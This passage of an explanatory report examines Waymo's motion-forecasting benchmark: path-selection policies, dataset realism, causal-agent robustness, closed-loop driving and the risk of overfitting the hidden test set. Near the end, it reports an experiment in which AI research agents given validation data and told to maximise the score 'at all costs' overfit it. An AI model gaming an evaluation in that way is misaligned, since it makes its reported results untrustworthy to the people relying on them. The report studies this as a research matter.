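- each time step: −Σₜ log Σₖ πₖₜ pₖₜ(yₜ)

Here pₖₜ(yₜ) is the probability density that component k of the distribution gives to the true position at time t, and π is the component's weight. In the second loss the weights can change over time, so a component may matter at three seconds and hardly count at eight. Knoche and colleagues call the models trained with these losses DONUT-NLL, after the negative log-likelihood. The results on the validation set were:

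| Training | Soft mAP, model's own six paths | Soft mAP, with policy | minFDE, model's own six paths | minFDE, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 0.343 | 0.476 | 1.05 m | 1.08 m |
| Whole path | 0.340 | 0.492 | 1.09 m | 1.04 m |
| Each time step | 0.360 | 0.508 | 1.22 m | 1.02 m |

With the winner-takes-all model, the selection policy alone raised soft mAP by 0.134, and retraining for each time step added another 0.032. The policy therefore accounted for about 80% of the total improvement, or 90% if the retraining is counted first. DONUT is an extreme case, because its original training suits Argoverse 2's distance metric and gives a poor soft mAP on Waymo's data.

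The policy made the winner-takes-all model's minFDE slightly worse because it chose the best points for the model's distribution, which the real outcomes didn't follow. Knoche and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it exposes badly calibrated uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's own six paths.

They also compared three shapes for the distribution around each predicted position. The best was the generalised Gaussian, a bell curve with an extra parameter that controls how sharp its peak is and how quickly its tails fall off. With this shape and the time-step loss, a single model had a soft mAP of 0.502 and a miss rate of 9.0% on the test set. Both are better than MTR v3's results, which used an ensemble and lidar. With the other policy, the same model's minFDE was 1.03 metres. The previous best in their comparison was 1.05 metres, from a version of IMPACT with about five times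 as many parameters.

No single set of six paths achieved all of these results. The set chosen for soft mAP had a minFDE of 1.33 metres, worse than MultiPath++'s in 2021.

### How much of the rise is better forecasting?

The same paper contains the best evidence on this question, because Knoche and colleagues also applied their policies to MTR as released in 2022, without changing the model. On the validation set, its mAP rose from 0.415 with its original suppression to 0.480. Its minFDE fell from 1.24 to 1.06 metres with the distance policy. An mAP of 0.480 is higher than the test result of any other single model in their comparison, including those from 2025.

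DONUT-NLL reached 0.507 and 1.01 metres on the same validation set. Dividing the difference between the two models into a part due to selection and a part due to the forecast gives:

| | MTR, original paths | MTR, with policy | DONUT-NLL, with policy | Share of the improvement due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.507 | 70% |
| minFDE | 1.24 m | 1.06 m | 1.01 m | 77% |

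By this estimate, between a quarter and a third of the progress from MTR in 2022 to DONUT-NLL in 2026 comes from better forecasting. The estimate rests on only two models, and Knoche and colleagues chose this version of DONUT-NLL from nine variants by its results on the validation set, which may slightly overstate its performance. The share was different before 2022, as the LSTM experiments show. Most of the large early gains came from giving models information about the map and the other agents.

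The policies had mixed results on QCNet, another open model from Argoverse 2. Its mAP rose, but in one version its minFDE more than doubled, from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. Knoche and colleagues attribute the increase to how QCNet represents uncertainty. QCNet aligns its distributions with the agent's last observed heading. That heading no longer fits after a bend, so QCNet makes the distributions wide in every direction, and the policy spreads its points too far apart. Their copy of QCNet may also have been weak, since its mAP before the policy was 0.29, while Zhou and colleagues report 0.45 on the same validation set.

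Joint prediction has a clearer example of a model that improved on everything at once. Zhou and colleagues report that a later version of ModeSeq had a soft mAP of 0.298 on the 2025 leaderboard, compared with 0.272 for the next entry. Its minFDE was 1.69 metres, and no other listed entry was below 2.08. It used one model and one set of paths for both metrics. Selecting for one metric usually worsens another, so a lead this wide on both is probably due mainly to better forecasts.

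### Should the benchmark score six paths or the whole forecast?

Knoche and colleagues want path selection to become part of the evaluation. If everyone used the same selection policies, differences in score would reflect the quality of the predicted distributions rather than each team's skill at picking paths. Waymo's submission format cannot hold a full distribution, so nobody can apply a common policy to the entries already on the leaderboard.

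There is also a good argument for scoring a small set. A planner has to react in a fraction of a second and can't examine every possibility. Eight agents with six paths each have about 1.7 million combined futures, and with 64 paths each they have about 280 trillion. Wu and colleagues add that a long list of unlikely paths without a sensible ranking could make a car brake abruptly in ordinary traffic. On this view, choosing a few representative paths is part of the forecasting task, and a model that does it badly deserves a lower score. Even models that can generate any number of futures have to narrow them down. MotionLM, the 2023 model by Seff and colleagues, samples many joint futures for interacting agents, then groups them into a few weighted ones for the benchmark.

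However, the paths behind DONUT-NLL's record would be of little use to a planner. The policy picks positions at three, five and eight seconds separately and joins them by rank, so one path may combine a position on the straight road at three seconds with one around the corner at eight, taken from a different manoeuvre. The positions in between are undefined, and Knoche and colleagues give no results for minADE or the overlap rate, which depend on them. They acknowledge this and say that the policies are only for evaluation and that a planner should apply its own policy to the same distribution.

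## Does a high score mean a model understands real driving?

The benchmark's scores measure how closely a model's forecasts match recorded tracks. A model could score well and still be a poor guide to real driving, because the tracks might misrepresent how traffic moves, the model might rely on irrelevant cues, or accurate forecasts might do little to help a car drive.

### Do the tracks match real traffic?

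Waymo's labelling software smooths each track using later frames, which might remove sudden braking or a hesitant start. To check for such differences, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with their own recordings in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* In January 2023 they filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, from a helicopter with a high-resolution camera, then extracted the tracks of the robotaxis and nearby cars from the video.

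Tracks taken from aerial video have errors too, so the team measured them. They picked 40 points along a 2.2 km street, noted the video frame in which each car passed a point, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with those in the extracted tracks. The average error along the road was 0.28 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. To remove the effect of this error, they used *simulation–extrapolation*. They added artificial noise of the same kind to the Phoenix tracks, observed how the results changed as the noise grew, and extended the trend back to zero noise. They could not do this for Waymo's tracks, which come without an error distribution.

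They compared three situations. At intersections, they measured the time between one car and the next as a queue moves off at a green light. They read the Phoenix times directly from the video, to within about 0.1 seconds. The two datasets did not differ significantly for human drivers behind either another human or a robotaxi, but they did for robotaxis behind human drivers. In that case, the time between cars was about 2 seconds in Phoenix, shorter than any in Waymo's data, but this result is based on only seven Phoenix cases.

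For a larger sample of human drivers, Zhang and colleagues turned to figures that Lin and Thomas published in 2005 from traffic cameras at three US intersections. The gaps in Waymo's data are longer at every place in the queue:

| Place in the queue | Lin and Thomas | Waymo's data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s | 0.58 s |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s | 0.38 s |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | 0.16 s |
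| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s | 0.28 s |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s | 0.35 s |

All five differences are statistically significant, but smoothing may not be the cause. The intersections are different, the measurements were taken many years apart, and Waymo chose its segments for their encounters, some of which would delay a queue of vehicles.

The other two situations were braking to a stop behind another car (38 cases from Phoenix, 775 from Waymo) and changing lanes (13 and 200). The team described each moment by quantities such as the gap to the next car and the difference in speed. They then measured the difference between manoeuvres using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses time so that a slightly later reaction doesn't count as different behaviour. Phoenix manoeuvres differed more from Waymo's than Waymo's did from one another, by 0.22 for braking and 0.18 for lane changes,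 in standardized units. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Waymo's data underrepresent short gaps and sharp braking.

The reported p-values (below 0.0001 for braking and 0.0086 for lane changes) make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test shuffled the distances between pairs of manoeuvres as if each were a separate observation, but all 2,600 distances between Phoenix and Waymo lane changes involve the same 13 Phoenix cases.

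Zhang and colleagues also warn that they cannot tell the possible causes apart. The two datasets differ in city, period, sensors and processing, and the robotaxis' software changed between the recordings, since Waymo's were made before its dataset was released in 2021. Waymo's data also don't mark which of the recording car's tracks come from manual driving, so people were probably driving some of the "autonomous" cars in the comparison.

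The doubt is most serious for researchers who use the dataset to study how people or robotaxis drive, but it could also affect forecasting. For a car waiting at a light, a predicted position must be within 3 metres lengthwise of the recorded one at eight seconds to count as a match. At 10 m/s, starting half a second late puts the car 5 metres behind. If Waymo's tracks show cars setting off too late, a model that learns the delay will also predict late starts on real roads. This will not lower its test score, because the test tracks have the same delay.

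The traffic light data has a clearer defect. Yan and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that 71.7% of the signal states in the raw data were unknown or missing. These gaps may be another reason traffic lights added so little to the LSTM's forecasts in Waymo's 2021 experiment.

### Do models use the right cues?

A driver pays attention to a few of the road users in view and ignores the rest. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Waymo, tested whether forecasting models do something similar. Five people watched each 20-second validation segment and marked every agent that influenced the driver of the recording car. An agent counted as *causal* if even one of them marked it, but only 13% of agents met this standard. Causal agents were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

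The researchers then deleted all non-causal agents from the validation windows and ran the models again. They scored only the forecast for the recording car, because the labels describe influences on that car alone. If the deleted agents had no effect on the driver, the forecast should stay much the same.

To measure the change, they took the difference in minADE before and after the deletion for each window, ignored its sign, and averaged over all windows:

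shift = (1/n) Σᵢ |minADE after deletion(i) − minADE before deletion(i)|

Ignoring the sign matters because the deletion often improved the forecast, reducing MultiPath++'s error in 43% of windows. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues later ran the same test on MTR and on their own model, CRiTIC, in *Curb Your Attention* (2024). CRiTIC estimates which agents influence one another and filters out most information about the rest. All the models in the table were trained to predict only the recording car's motion.

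| Model | Tested by | minADE before | minADE after | Shift | Shift as a share of minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Roelofs and colleagues | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MTR | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
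| CRiTIC, keeping 20% of links between agents | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, keeping 4% of links | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

The average error rose by only 3% to 6%, so the problem would barely show in an ordinary benchmark score. Most individual forecasts also changed little, but some moved by more than a metre and a few by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, SceneTransformer stopped predicting the right turn that the car made.

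Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may have learned coincidences in the training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. The training data may also have contained few such empty scenes. Finally, the models may use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though they receive a map. Some forecasts broke road rules once those vehicles were removed, which supports this explanation. Training MultiPath++ with stationary agents deleted at random reduced its shift and its ordinary error, which fits the first two explanations.

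However, a large shift does not always mean that a model is wrong. The labellers did not have to mark cars that influenced the recording car only indirectly. If the recording car stood behind a queue of five, they only had to mark the car directly in front. Deleting the other four gives that car an open road, so a good model should predict that it will drive off and the recording car will follow.

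Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. They simulated crowds of pedestrians so that they could remove a person and rerun the scene to find the true effect. Pedestrians often changed their paths when more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours were removed. Recent models performed fairly well when truly irrelevant neighbours were removed, but had trouble with indirect influence. The simulated crowds follow simple avoidance rules, so we can't use them to determine how much of the shift in Waymo's data is legitimate.

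A small shift isn't always good either because, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out, a model that ignored all other agents would pass the test perfectly. Before any deletion, their most robust version of CRiTIC had an error 15% higher than MTR's.

A better test therefore also checks that models respond when relevant agents are removed. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) made both checks on MTR and EDA models they had trained on a fifth of Waymo's data. Deleting the non-causal agents changed minADE by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA. Deleting the causal agents changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%, although there are far fewer of them. Both models therefore respond more to the agents that people consider important.

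Jost and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models' use of other agents is unstable. For each agent, they calculated a *Shapley value*, the average change in a model's error when that agent is added to different combinations of the others. For MTR, the agents that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast. The other agents that helped varied from one training run to the next, seemingly at random.

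They also compared forecasts made with all agents, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The figures below are minADE. The MTR and EDA rows cover Waymo scenes with at most 24 agents. The BeTop and QEANet rows each cover a different set of scenes, so their errors can't be compared with each other or with those of MTR and EDA.

| Model and data | All agents | Helpful agents only | No other agents |
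|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 0.841 m |
| BeTop, Waymo (joint prediction) | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.203 m | 1.106 m | 1.317 m |

Jost and colleagues write that the good and bad influences of other agents nearly cancel out. On nuScenes, unhelpful agents did take away almost half of the possible benefit for QEANet. But for marginal prediction on Waymo's data, they took away less than 4% of it, and other agents cut the error by a fifth or more. Even these losses are probably overestimates, because the researchers used the true future to decide which agents were helpful.

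*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) changed the scenes as well as deleting agents. It re-split about 45,000 Waymo scenes, setting aside the 15% with the most non-causal agents, and deleted those agents. Four models (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR) had 23% to 35% worse minADE on these scenes than on the validation scenes. The scenes themselves account for some of this, since a simple model that uses neither the map nor other agents also did 6% worse on minADE and 12% worse on minFDE.

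When the researchers instead held out unusual road layouts, the four models' minADE was 10% to 26% worse, while the simple model's hardly changed. The held-out layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, which ought to be easy. This suggests some of what the models learn about roads doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, though the researchers trained each model only once per data split.

### Do better forecasts make a car drive better?

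A more accurate model does not necessarily predict safer paths. In Navarro and colleagues' ordinary random split, Wayformer's minADE on the test scenes was less than a quarter of the simple model's, but its predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another agent's recorded path in 6.1% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the simple model.

Waymo's challenge is an *open-loop* evaluation. The server compares the model's forecast with the recording, and the forecast has no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* evaluation, a planner uses the forecast to steer a simulated car, and the new situation becomes the next input. If a model wrongly predicts that a cyclist will turn, the car may brake, and the forecast a tenth of a second later starts from a slower car. Some errors correct themselves this way before they matter, while others build up. A forecast that flips between "turns" and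 "goes straight" can make a car brake repeatedly, but the challenge cannot detect the flipping because it requires only one forecast per window.

Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark, which requires 32 simulated futures per scene, is closed-loop. A model must move the agents in steps of a tenth of a second, and each step depends on what the agents have done so far (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*).

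Under the 2023 rules, the server calculates nine measurements for each agent, including speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. For each measurement it does the following:

1. It sorts the values from the 32 simulations into a histogram.
2. It looks up how probable the histogram makes each value in the real recording. If 30% of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the probability is 0.3.
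3. It averages these probabilities over time on a logarithmic scale, so that values the simulations rarely produced pull the result down sharply.

The method does not tie values to exact moments, so a simulated car may brake a little earlier or later than the real one. The benchmark rewards a realistic range of behaviour, whereas minADE rewards a single predicted path close to the real one. Most entrants in 2023 built their simulators on marginal forecasting models, so progress in forecasting helps with simulation. But the benchmark does not test whether a car drives better with one forecasting model than with another. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes bringing it closer to such a test by also scoring the agents that CausalAgents marks as influencing the recording car.

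In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight forecasting methods with two planners in a simulator of crowded traffic and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. A method's average error on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with its driving score, and with the more sophisticated planner, methods with larger errors tended to drive better. The error measured during the simulated drives correlated much more strongly with the driving score. The researchers attribute 70% to 77% of the discrepancy to other road users reacting to the car, which a fixed recording cannot show. However, this second error and the driving score come from the same simulations, so difficult traffic could worsen both.

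Computing time also affected the driving score. A constant-velocity forecast takes about a millisecond and scored 0.753 when the simulator ran in real time. LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the simulator ran 30 times slower to give both methods enough time, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. Waymo's current ranking does not measure computing time.

The most relevant evidence for the models on Waymo's leaderboard comes from *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025). They trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot on several datasets, including Waymo's, and connected each to two planners in the nuPlan simulator, using scenes in which the car's path conflicted with another road user's. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases versions with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving as good as the full models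 did, or better. The quality of the driving also depended on how well a model suited the planner and how consistent its forecasts were from one moment to the next, though Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between consistency and driving.

The other road users in Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but Montali and colleagues note that road users simulated this way seem far more aggressive than real drivers because they never give way. The models were also close in accuracy. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, only 8 centimetres of error separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard. A weak link between accuracy and driving performance over such a narrow range doesn't mean that large differences in accuracy are unimportant.

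Two studies from 2026 examine a related task, in which an end-to-end model plans its own car's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, with a p-value of 0.43. Smaller errors went with better driving, as expected, but those two figures imply a sample of about seven models, too few to rule out either a strong link or none. NAVSIM's score, which judges a planned path by criteria such as collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight models. NAVSIM also works from recordings, so an open-loop test can be informative if it measures the right things.

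*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives an example of how distance from a human driver's path can be a poor measure of driving quality. One model, VaVAM, planned paths closer to the human driver's in simulations that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in those it completed (2.0 metres). Crashes may be more common in slow, dense traffic, where all distances are shorter. But a correction that moved the planned paths by only centimetres raised the driving score by 16.5 points for VaVAM and by 9.5 points for another model, UniAD, even though it left UniAD's paths slightly further from the human driver's.

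In the same experiments, conflicts were most common in the middle of the planned path. They affected 1.2% of the first planned positions, 8.2% of those at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% of the last ones. If forecasts of other road users fail in a similar way, Waymo's ranking could fail to reflect those errors, because soft mAP uses only the predicted positions at three, five and eight seconds.

Distance errors are still useful. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a scene-dependent way of evaluating forecasts, keeps them as one component because they are often sufficient where there is little interaction, as on a motorway. The studies above deal mainly with distance errors, so they provide little evidence about soft mAP, which could be a better guide for some planners. One of the two planners that Bouzidi and colleagues used considers only the most probable path for each road user, and soft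 mAP, unlike minADE, depends on whether a model ranks its paths correctly.

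## How does the hidden test set work, and what does it protect against?

A benchmark score is good evidence of forecasting skill only if neither the model nor its designers knew the answers. Waymo helps ensure this by hiding the test futures and limiting how often a team can submit forecasts for scoring, but it has much less control over how a team produces its forecasts and which results the team reports.

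### From a test window to the leaderboard

Entrants sign in with a Google account, accept the dataset licence and the contest rules, and download the test windows. For each window, a model takes the 11 published samples and the map as input and predicts the paths of the listed agents. The entrant puts the predictions for all the windows into Waymo's required file format, compresses them and uploads them. An entry can contain up to 34 million positions, since there are about 44,000 windows with up to 768 positions in each.

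Under the official rules for the 2025 contests, teams also submit a method name, a short description that Waymo may publish, and their members' names and affiliations (Waymo, 2025). The server compares the predictions with the withheld futures, and the leaderboard displays the top 100 entries. An upload that ends in an error doesn't count as an attempt. A new upload with the same account and method name overwrites the earlier one.

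The server receives only predictions, not the model. As Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, an organiser who receives only a list of answers can't tell how the entrant produced them. Several of Waymo's rules therefore depend on the teams' honesty.

### The rules for entrants

Waymo mostly doesn't give reasons for its rules, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

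| Rule in 2025 | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Three test submissions per challenge every 30 days | Slows down tuning on the test set |
| One account per team, and no one on two teams in the same challenge | Stops a team from multiplying its attempts |
| A different model for each submission, not the same one at another stage of training or with slightly changed parameters | Stops a team from entering near-copies and keeping the luckiest |
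| No manual labelling | Keeps people from doing part of the model's work |
| No training data from outside the Waymo Open Dataset, with exceptions for pretraining | Makes the entries easier to compare |

A company may have only one team per challenge, but a university may have several. The limit of three applies to interaction prediction and, according to the challenge's page, also to marginal motion prediction. Teams can submit validation set forecasts for scoring as often as they like, but those scores don't appear on the leaderboard and aren't eligible for prizes.

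The exceptions for pretraining are broad. Teams may pretrain on ImageNet and COCO, two collections of photographs, or on KITTI, a driving dataset. They may also use any pretrained model publicly available to researchers. The rules don't restrict what such a model was trained on, so a team could use a public model trained on another company's driving data, although it could not train a private component on the same data.

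Waymo's official rules for the 2025 interaction contest use minADE to break ties in soft mAP, while its challenge page lists miss rate as the secondary metric. The rules govern the prizes and describe such ties as unlikely, so the discrepancy probably had no effect.

### How much can luck add to a score?

Every test set contains some cases that happen to suit a particular model. If a team submits many models and reports the best result, it selects partly for this luck, so the score overstates how well the model would do on new scenes, even though the team has never seen the test labels.

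Suppose a model's true miss rate is 0.12 and the test set has 100,000 independent agents. The standard error of the measured miss rate is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100,000) ≈ 0.001

Three submissions every 30 days add up to about 36 a year. If a team enters k equally good models, the best of them will look better than it is by an average of at most

standard error × √(2 ln k)

For 36 entries, the square root is 2.7 and the advantage is at most about 0.003, so the team might report a miss rate of 11.7% instead of 12%.

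The real margin could be larger. Agents in the same segment share a junction, a traffic light and often a traffic jam, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on others. In the extreme case, all agents in a segment succeed or fail together, and the test set has only about 15,500 independent cases, one per segment. Many teams also compete. If 100 each used their full allowance, they would submit 3,600 entries in a year, and the top entry would be the luckiest of a much larger group.

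| Largest average advantage from luck | Best of 36 entries | Best of 3,600 entries |
|---|---|---|
| All agents independent | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| All agents in a segment succeed or fail together | 0.007 | 0.011 |

A hundredfold increase in entries raises the advantage by only about half, because the advantage grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of entries. Correlation between agents matters more. Both rows probably overstate the effect in one respect, because similar models tend to fail on the same agents, so their scores differ less than the formula assumes.

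Soft mAP, which decides the ranking, is more sensitive to luck than the miss rate because it gives rare manoeuvres heavy weight. If the test set has only about 23 cyclists making left U-turns, as estimated earlier, differences in the models' predictions for those cyclists alone could give the best of 36 equally good models an advantage of up to 0.007 in soft mAP. With four times as many such cyclists, the advantage could be up to about 0.004. Some neighbouring leaderboard entries are only 0.001 apart.

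### When test scores guide the next model

The calculation above assumes that a team fixes its models in advance. In practice, researchers use each score to decide what to try next, so information about the test set gradually enters the design of their models. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse, and in the worst case it can make scores far less reliable than luck alone would.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes. They kept the attributes that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and had these vote on the label. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy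 on new data of this kind, but theirs scored over 63% on the test examples because the vote combined 500 attributes that each, by coincidence, matched the test labels slightly better than chance.

The procedure used the test set to check 10,000 attributes. At 36 submissions a year, a team would need almost 280 years to make as many separate checks, so Waymo's limit rules out a direct copy of this experiment.

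Dwork and colleagues also proposed a safer way to answer such questions, called Thresholdout. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the researcher learns little except that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the test result with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

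Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard method called the Ladder. Competitors see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin; otherwise, the old score stays. This keeps them from building on small gains that came from luck. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under ordinary scoring, but only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number under the Ladder.

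Waymo's rules and challenge pages don't mention either mechanism. The company relies on submission limits, which Blum and Hardt count among the "poorly understood heuristics" of existing competitions.

The rule of one account per team also matters in theory. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant controls several accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder leaderboard algorithm needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Honest teams create a milder version of this problem when they read one another's papers and adopt methods that scored well on the same test set.

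Publishing several metrics can increase the test set size needed to withstand repeated submissions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that judge models by several criteria, so that different users may prefer different winners. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 36 submissions to 3,600 multiplies the logarithm by 2.3 and the square root by 10.

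They tested this on the recorded results of four language-model benchmarks. Their simulated attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models, then used the feedback to assemble a final entry. In one version, the attacker received only new records in the overall score. In the other, it also received the per-task results of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

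| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Results by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the reused test data and fresh data, in percentage points | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Attacks that ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data | 49% | 95% |

The gaps are the 90th percentile of the largest gap in each attack, so they describe bad cases. Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP but also publishes other metrics, which gives teams more than one number to optimise. However, the attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. At the rate Waymo allows, one team would need 57 years to make 2,048 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem occurs in ordinary research.

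### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which supplies the scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If competitors overfit the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. The possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy, even among the best entries. They therefore question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable.

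Most of the exceptions had a very small test set or a public part that differed systematically from the private one. In one competition, the test data were brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers split them by person. In another, the two parts had 400 and 100 examples. Waymo's test set is large, but some of its behaviour buckets are probably small, and these have the same weight in soft mAP as the large ones. The Kaggle results also come from classification, and the study leaves open whether tasks that predict quantities, such as motion forecasting, are more prone to overfitting.

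The study is sometimes cited for more than it tested. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, credits it with showing that public Kaggle scores predict private rankings very well. But Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes in rank, because when many entries have almost the same score, ordinary noise can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. The same applies to the top of Waymo's leaderboard, where many scores are nearly equal.

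Rebuilding old test sets provides a second kind of evidence. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). However, the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from years of tuning to the old test set, the later models should have lost more of their lead. The 2019 paper's suggested explanation for the drop is that the new images were slightly harder.

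One possible reason for the lack of overfitting is that successful methods are usually simple to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight datasets, one agent developed a model while receiving scores on validation data. A second agent then received only the training data and a summary of the method, limited to 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Even with 32 tokens, the second agent largely matched the first agent's results. Such a short summary can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set, so most of the first agent's gains could not have come from overfitting to it.

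The theory behind that experiment also gives a worst-case limit for Waymo's test. Suppose a team learns only whether each of its 36 submissions beat its previous best. There are at most 2³⁶ possible sequences of feedback, and with n independent cases, the error is at most

√(ln(2 × 2³⁶ / 0.05) / 2n)

with 95% confidence. For 15,500 independent segments, this comes to 0.03, or three percentage points of miss rate. The limit holds however cleverly the team uses those answers, which is why it is so much looser than the estimates for luck alone. It does not cover what the team learns from the exact scores or from other teams' results.

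Bertran and colleagues also produced overfitting on purpose. They let agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. The experiment changed both the agents' access and their instructions, so it can't separate the two effects. It still supports keeping the answers away from anyone with a strong incentive to win.

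The risk of overfitting to a hidden test set also depends on its size and the number of submissions. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Waymo has far more test cases and allows each team far fewer attempts.

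No one has published a comparable check of Waymo's test set, and the company could not easily run one. Waymo has each entry's predictions only for the existing windows, so the teams would have to rerun their old models on new scenes. Waymo's rules also don't mention a private part of the test set, like Kaggle's, for the final ranking.

Comparing test scores with scores on the validation set, whose answers are public, gives a rough idea of how much open answers matter. The two sets seem about equally difficult, since Waymo's LSTM scored almost the same on both in 2021, with an average error for vehicles of 1.34 metres on each. MTR's mAP was 0.415 on the validation set and 0.413 on the test set. DONUT-NLL, which Knoche and colleagues chose from nine variants based on validation results, fell from 0.507 to 0.499. That drop of 0.008 could come from choosing the variant this way or from chance.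 It is small compared with the progress since 2022, but larger than many gaps between neighbouring entries.

### How well are the test futures sealed?

The test windows overlap, so the published second of one window can fall inside the withheld future of another. The table shows the extent of this exposure within each test set, inferred from the start times that Ettinger and colleagues give, not from a test on the files.

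| Test set | Start of window | Part of the withheld future visible in a later window | Positions affected, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 s | 4 to 5 seconds ahead | 3 |
| Standard | 5 s | 4 to 5 seconds ahead | 3 |
| Standard | 10 s | none | 0 |
| Interactive | 4 s | the first 2 seconds | 4 |
| Interactive | 5 s | the first second | 2 |
| Interactive | 6 s | none | 0 |

In both sets, one eighth of the positions that a model must predict are visible. The effect on the ranking differs because soft mAP uses only the positions at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. In the standard set, the visible part includes the 5-second position in two of the three windows. In the interactive set, the visible part ends before the 3-second position, so it could affect minADE but not soft mAP. Waymo cut both sets from the same segments, so the total exposure is somewhat larger than the table shows.

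There is no evidence that any entrant has used the overlap, but Waymo does not seem to have addressed it. Waymo mentions on its data page that the windows have "varying overlap" but doesn't discuss what this means for the test set, and neither do Ettinger and colleagues. No independent study of it appears to exist. The official rules don't specifically ban using the overlap, although they allow Waymo to remove entries for reasons of fairness. Waymo could look for misuse by checking whether an entry does unusually badly, compared with its rivals, on the last window of each segment, since no later window shows what happens next.

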